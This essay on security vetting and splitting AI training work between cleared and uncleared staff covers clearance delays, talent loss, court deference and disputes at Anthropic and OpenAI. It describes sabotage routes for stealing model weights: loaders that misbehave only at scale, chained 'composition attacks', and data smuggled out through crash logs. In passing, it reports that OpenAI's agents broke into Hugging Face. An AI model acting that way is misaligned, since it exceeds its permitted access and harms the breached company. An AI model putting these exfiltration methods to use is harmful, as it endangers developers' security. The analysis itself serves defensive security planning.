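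**Testing.** The draft allows code that people haven't fully reviewed to run in confined environments outside the enclaves, so a cleared colleague can first try the new loader on a small model. If the company uses only the tests that the engineer wrote, she controls what they show. A malicious loader could work correctly on eight chips and start dropping certain documents only when it detects that it is running on thousands. A loader is fairly easy to check independently, because the old and new versions should deliver the same text in the same order. The cleared team can compare their output record by record at full scale.

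A change to the learning method is much harder to check. It is supposed to produce a different model, so the team has no correct result to compare it with. If the new model is slightly worse at finding security flaws, for example, the team may be unable to tell whether that was an accident.

**Signing.** The cleared team builds the program from the source code it reviewed, on its own machines, and signs the result. It should not accept a finished program from the engineer, who could have compiled it from different code. The signature then proves that the enclave is running the version the team approved, though the team could have been wrong to approve it.

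**Execution.** The chips run only signed programs, but several approved operations may be harmful in combination. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. One approved program might copy a block of weights into a buffer, and another might send a buffer's contents to a log. An attacker who can run one right after the other may be able to leak the weights. Reviewers who look at each change separately, perhaps months apart, could easily miss the danger. The draft suggests having the chip's built-in software enforce an approved sequence of operations, or combining operations into larger units that the team has checked as a whole. The physical cap on outgoing data would still make it impractical to steal a whole model this way.

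**Debugging.** On the ninth day the run crashes inside the new loader. The engineer could probably find the fault in an hour if she saw the full error message, but it includes the size of the model's layers and the names of its data sets. The cleared team has to remove those details before she sees the message, and may remove the clue she needs. The cleared engineers can't experiment on the failed machine because the draft bans interactive coding in enclaves. Even a line that prints one extra value has to be tested and signed.

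The delay can be expensive. Suppose the team needs six attempts to find the fault. At 20 minutes each on an open cluster, that takes two hours. If testing and signing add four hours to each attempt, it takes 26 hours. With 20,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each, the cost rises from $80,000 to about $1 million. In practice the team would probably go back to the old loader, restart from the last checkpoint and look for the fault separately, so it would lose little more than the 5 percent gain in speed. It can't go back to the old code if the new code does something the old code couldn't.

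If the engineer is working for a foreign state, she could also write the loader to crash on purpose and hide a few secret settings in the error message that comes back to her. The cleared team should therefore describe the fault in its own words and never forward the raw log.

The cleared side relies on the uncleared engineer least in signing, because it can do all of that work itself, and most in review, because she understands the code better than anyone. It can reduce that reliance by having a cleared specialist rewrite the most sensitive parts from her description. For the rest of the code, the company should screen everyone whose work regularly enters the cleared run, even if the government doesn't.

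### Is the split worth the trouble?

Expert reviewers are the scarcest resource in this arrangement. Suppose 300 uncleared engineers each submit five changes a week, and a tenth of the changes are meant for the cleared run. If two cleared experts each spend an hour reviewing every change meant for the run, the company needs about eight full-time reviewers. If all 1,500 changes go into the run, it needs 75. AI tools that help engineers write more code will increase the load, and a company short of reviewers will be tempted to use people who can't fully follow the changes, as Microsoft did. A cleared core therefore works best when it accepts few changes and runs software that has been stable for a while, but researchers working on a new model like to change the software often.

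Some duplication is also unavoidable. The cleared team may know that a promising method fails in very large models while an uncleared team spends three months discovering the same thing. A manager who knows the result can tell the uncleared team to stop, but doing so reveals that the method doesn't work. Companies already accept this kind of waste when they keep projects secret from each other, and it may be worth accepting to protect a result that would save a rival a billion-dollar mistake. For smaller secrets, telling the uncleared team is probably better.

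Uncleared staff can learn a lot from what the cleared side asks them to do. If a team has to write software that passes data through the same layers several times, its members can guess that the next model uses recurrent depth. Purchase orders, sudden transfers of staff and the speed of the finished product give further hints. The cleared side can reveal less by asking for general-purpose tools instead of ones that fit its exact design, but these usually run more slowly and take longer to write, and some hints will still get out. A split is much better at protecting the weights, which nobody can reconstruct from hints, than at protecting the broad idea behind a technique. The exact settings that make the technique work are harder to protect than the weights but easier than the broad idea.

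The division may also damage relations between colleagues. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one person warned that a blunt restriction on foreign staff can "slow patching, fracture teams, and push workarounds into less transparent channels". Such workarounds are also a security problem. If an uncleared engineer can't get an error message through the official system, a sympathetic colleague may read it out over the phone.

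Defenders of a split can argue that foreign staff may be worse off without one. In June, foreign staff lost all access to two models, whereas a planned split would at least have left them with useful work and a way to submit it. The resentment would probably be milder if access depended on each person's job and conduct, and if the company let people reach senior posts on either side. But a company that wants foreign citizens on the cleared side would need private vetting, or a government check that doesn't require citizenship.

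A split makes most sense for work that is valuable to protect and needs little outside help, such as storing the weights, managing the keys and operating a finished model. Early research is a poor candidate, because researchers change the code many times a day and don't yet know which ideas will matter. A large training run falls between the two. A developer could test its readiness for a split by having only the proposed cleared team train a medium-sized model for two weeks, and recording each time someone had to call an uncleared colleague for help. Each call would reveal a person to vet, a tool to improve or knowledge the cleared team lacks.

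## What is lost as more roles are vetted?

Each role a developer adds to its vetting list makes theft somewhat harder. But the developer also loses some of the people who might have filled that role, waits months for others, and gives an outside agency a say over who works there. These drawbacks are worth accepting for the few people who could take the model weights, but they become harder to justify as the list grows.

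### Where leading researchers come from

CSET, a Georgetown research group, found that 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security dates the finding to July 2023, but CSET was describing the researchers as of September 2022. It identified 217 people by searching AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for the most prolific and most cited authors. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and nine from Taiwan.

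These 217 people are a poor sample of a developer's staff, because about 74 percent held university posts while they were publishing and most were late in their careers or retired. Developers don't publish their own figures, but broader counts also find a large foreign share. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that in 2019 only 31 percent of AI researchers at US institutions came from the United States, while 27 percent came from China. Just Security cites a count in which 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

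Foreign researchers who came to the United States have mostly stayed. In 2022, 87 percent of those in CSET's group still had a US affiliation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States keeps most of its top Chinese-origin AI researchers, but saw signs in limited data that more talented researchers were choosing never to leave China. Strict vetting might therefore hurt recruitment more than retention. A company would have trouble noticing this loss because it can't count the people who decided not to apply.

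### Who would refuse, and who would fail?

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers would refuse government vetting or fail it, but an invented example shows how the citizenship rule for clearances could cause the largest loss. At the illustrative company of 5,000, the rule excludes 140 of the 700 researchers who know important secrets. If 5 percent of the other 560 refuse to apply and officials turn down 2 percent of applicants, the company loses another 39, for a total of 179.

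If the government used a check that was open to non-citizens, the company would lose only 48 people at the same rates. The real loss would probably be higher, because officials may be warier of applicants whose lives abroad they can't investigate. But even if they refused a fifth of the foreign applicants, the company would lose about 72. On these assumptions, the company would lose more people to the citizenship rule than to the investigations.

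The most serious losses are among researchers. A company can usually find another identity administrator, and many of the investigators it recruits from government will have held clearances before. But it may have no substitute for someone who is the first to make a new training method work. Interpretability researchers are also hard to replace, and they need deep vetting wherever their tools expose the full weights. A founder who can't get a clearance is an even bigger problem, though it involves only one person.

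### Eight months for a clearance

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee recently took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Officials took 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days. If algorithms keep improving at their 2012 to 2023 rate, the computing power needed for a given result will halve in about the time a Top Secret applicant waits. A researcher hired for her knowledge of current methods could lose much of that advantage before she starts work.

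Some people wait far longer than the average. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives an average of 60 days for the fastest 90 percent of investigations for high-risk jobs. ClearanceJobs' average of 97 days includes all cases. The two figures cover somewhat different groups, but if the groups were the same, the slowest tenth of investigations would take about 430 days on average. People with relatives, degrees and former employers abroad are likely to be in that slowest tenth.

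The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people can start work before the final decision, after a preliminary one based on evidence such as clean forms and fingerprints, although only about half of the agencies supplied data. Starting early could suit a researcher who is joining a less sensitive project. It is too risky for a weight custodian, so the jobs that most need vetting face the full delay.

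Moving someone who is already vetted should be quicker. Within the War Department, accepting an earlier decision takes up to two days if the new job is at the same level or lower. But contractors complain that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop a move to another contract or programme, with no reliable timetable for clearing it. The number of such alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. AI researchers often change projects, so a company that required a separate government approval for each compartment would face these delays repeatedly.

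Government agencies face the same delays. In September the cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, is trying out a contract that would speed up clearances for start-ups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). Because this depends on a defence contract, it might not help people who train commercial models.

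### The price of each added group

The table gives rough numbers for each extension of the example company's list, if a fifth of every group are non-citizens and every new case takes 243 days.

| Group added | People | Non-citizens | New cases a year | Waiting time created each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians, administrators and executives | 345 | 69 | 138 | 92 person-years |
| Researchers who know several parts of the recipe | 69 | 14 | 28 | 18 person-years |
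| Other researchers with important secrets | 616 | 123 | 246 | 164 person-years |
| Everyone else on the protected network | 1,470 | 294 | 588 | 391 person-years |

People can do other work while they wait, so the last column overstates the loss and is more useful for comparing groups. Also vetting the 69 best-informed researchers adds little to the loss, and any one of them could describe a large part of the recipe to a foreign intelligence service.

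The company would lose about nine times as much by vetting the next 616 people, each of whom knows only one part. That loss is justified only for those whose part would give a rival a lasting advantage. The company would clearly lose more than it gains by vetting the last group, because a citizenship rule would exclude 294 people who could do comparatively little harm.

### Why courts rarely overturn a refusal

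The agency that approves the people on the list gains power over the company, and American courts do little to limit that power. The number of people on the list therefore measures only part of what is lost.

The leading case concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Navy submarine facility in Washington state. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some convictions and his past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's judgement that Egan was a risk. The board could review whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the required procedure.

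The court reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about someone's future behaviour, that outsiders are badly placed to second-guess it, and that officials should resolve doubts in favour of security. Judges have since declined to review the merits of most clearance decisions. They sometimes hear claims that an agency broke its own rules or violated the Constitution, though they disagree about the limits of this review.

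This deference is easier to defend when a mistaken refusal keeps someone away from the government's own secrets. If vetting covered commercial AI work, the same mistake could keep a person out of much of a private industry.

### Oppenheimer, Krebs and Anthropic

Officials have used clearances against people whose views they disliked. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission charged him with past communist associations, most of which officials had known about when they cleared him, and with opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, and the commission agreed by four to one. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and the Energy Secretary vacated the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

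Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was technical advice, but it was used against him as evidence about his character. AI researchers give similar advice. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. A hostile adjudicator might treat a signature on that letter as evidence of divided loyalty, though a fair one would ignore it.

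An administration can also put pressure on a whole company. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, the former head of CISA. Trump had dismissed him in 2020 after Krebs vouched for the security of that year's election. The order also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. The order contained no allegation of misconduct by these people. Krebs resigned a week later.

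SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. A developer with 1,030 vetted people, including everyone who can repair its identity system or restart a training run, would be far more vulnerable. If the law required them to have approval to do that work, a suspension could halt the company's main business within days.

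The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms, not clearances, but it shows how hard the government may press an AI developer. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days in February to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.

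Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

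NSPM-11, the June memorandum that offers help with vetting, also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Hegseth is among the officials directed to offer that help. Anthropic would therefore be asking his department, which had called its product a security risk, to help decide which of its employees were trustworthy.

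Anthropic could keep selling Claude to other customers during the dispute, and it won one of its two cases. If the Pentagon had also had the power to approve or reject Anthropic's weight custodians, it could have disrupted the commercial business too. Under *Egan*, a court would probably have examined the Pentagon's reasons much less closely.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Dissent can be risky at an AI company even without government involvement. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

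OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo quoted in the same article, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

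Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

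Wang's case involved an executive's email inbox, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She says she asked for her access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking the story about OpenAI's new model architecture, and they say their dismissal has frightened former colleagues who work with outside safety groups.

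An outsider can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers allegedly disclosed. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so they may have followed the usual practice and still broken a rule. They want OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, and the company says it agrees with their recommendations.

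### What vetting would add to the pressure

Government vetting could make a dispute like this much worse for the employee. Defence contractors must report adverse information about their cleared staff, and mishandling protected information can count against someone under the clearance guidelines. If AI developers had the same duty, an employer's accusation could start a government review. A researcher who loses a job at OpenAI can apply to Anthropic or Google, but if all three required the same government approval, a researcher who lost it couldn't do comparable work at any of them.

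Safety researchers would also have more foreign contacts to report than most of their colleagues, because they talk to evaluators, academics and officials in several countries. An investigator who doesn't know the field could find a long list of such contacts suspicious. Some researchers might avoid those conversations to keep their records simple.

Existing whistleblower laws would help only partly. Federal rules bar agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a disclosure through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Those channels are meant mainly for reporting government wrongdoing, so a researcher worried about a commercial model may not know whether they apply. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but a state law can't control a federal agency's decision about a clearance.

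Frightened staff are bad for security too. Colleagues may keep quiet about worrying behaviour if they think a report will destroy an innocent person's career. An employee approached by a foreign recruiter may hide it for fear of losing access.

### Narrow lists, appeals and advice

Vetting only a narrow list of roles is the best way to limit the loss of talent and delays. It does less to limit government leverage, because an agency can halt a company's work by suspending twenty people if nobody else can do their jobs. The company should therefore have a few more vetted custodians than it needs. Even a short list can include many of the company's most likely critics, since safety researchers often need unusually deep access to models. With safer research tools, most of them would not need vetting.

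Appeal rights would help people whom officials refuse by mistake. Defence contractors' employees can already ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Congress could go further, because *Egan* left it free to provide for judicial review of clearance decisions. If Congress creates a new kind of vetting for AI work, it could let courts examine the evidence in private and require officials to give a reason for suspending each person. That would make it much harder to suspend a whole workforce over one colleague. An appeal also has to be quick, and the company should keep paying the employee until it is decided.

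Under Just Security's proposal, officials would advise the employer, and the company would make the final decision. The proposal would also base the outcome on a person's contacts and conduct, which should rule out considering their opinions about AI policy. But a developer that depends on government contracts may feel obliged to follow every recommendation, and a manager could use a secret warning as an excuse to remove a critic. The agency should therefore tell the employee in writing what kind of concern it has, even if it must withhold the evidence, and an independent panel should be able to see the full file. The company should normally restrict the person's access rather than dismiss them.

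If officials can only advise, a company could ignore a sound warning and have its weights stolen. How binding the advice should be may depend on the role. A board could reasonably commit in advance to following official advice to withhold access, subject to appeal, from anyone who could copy the weights without help. The company should be free to disagree when the advice concerns a researcher who knows one useful technique.
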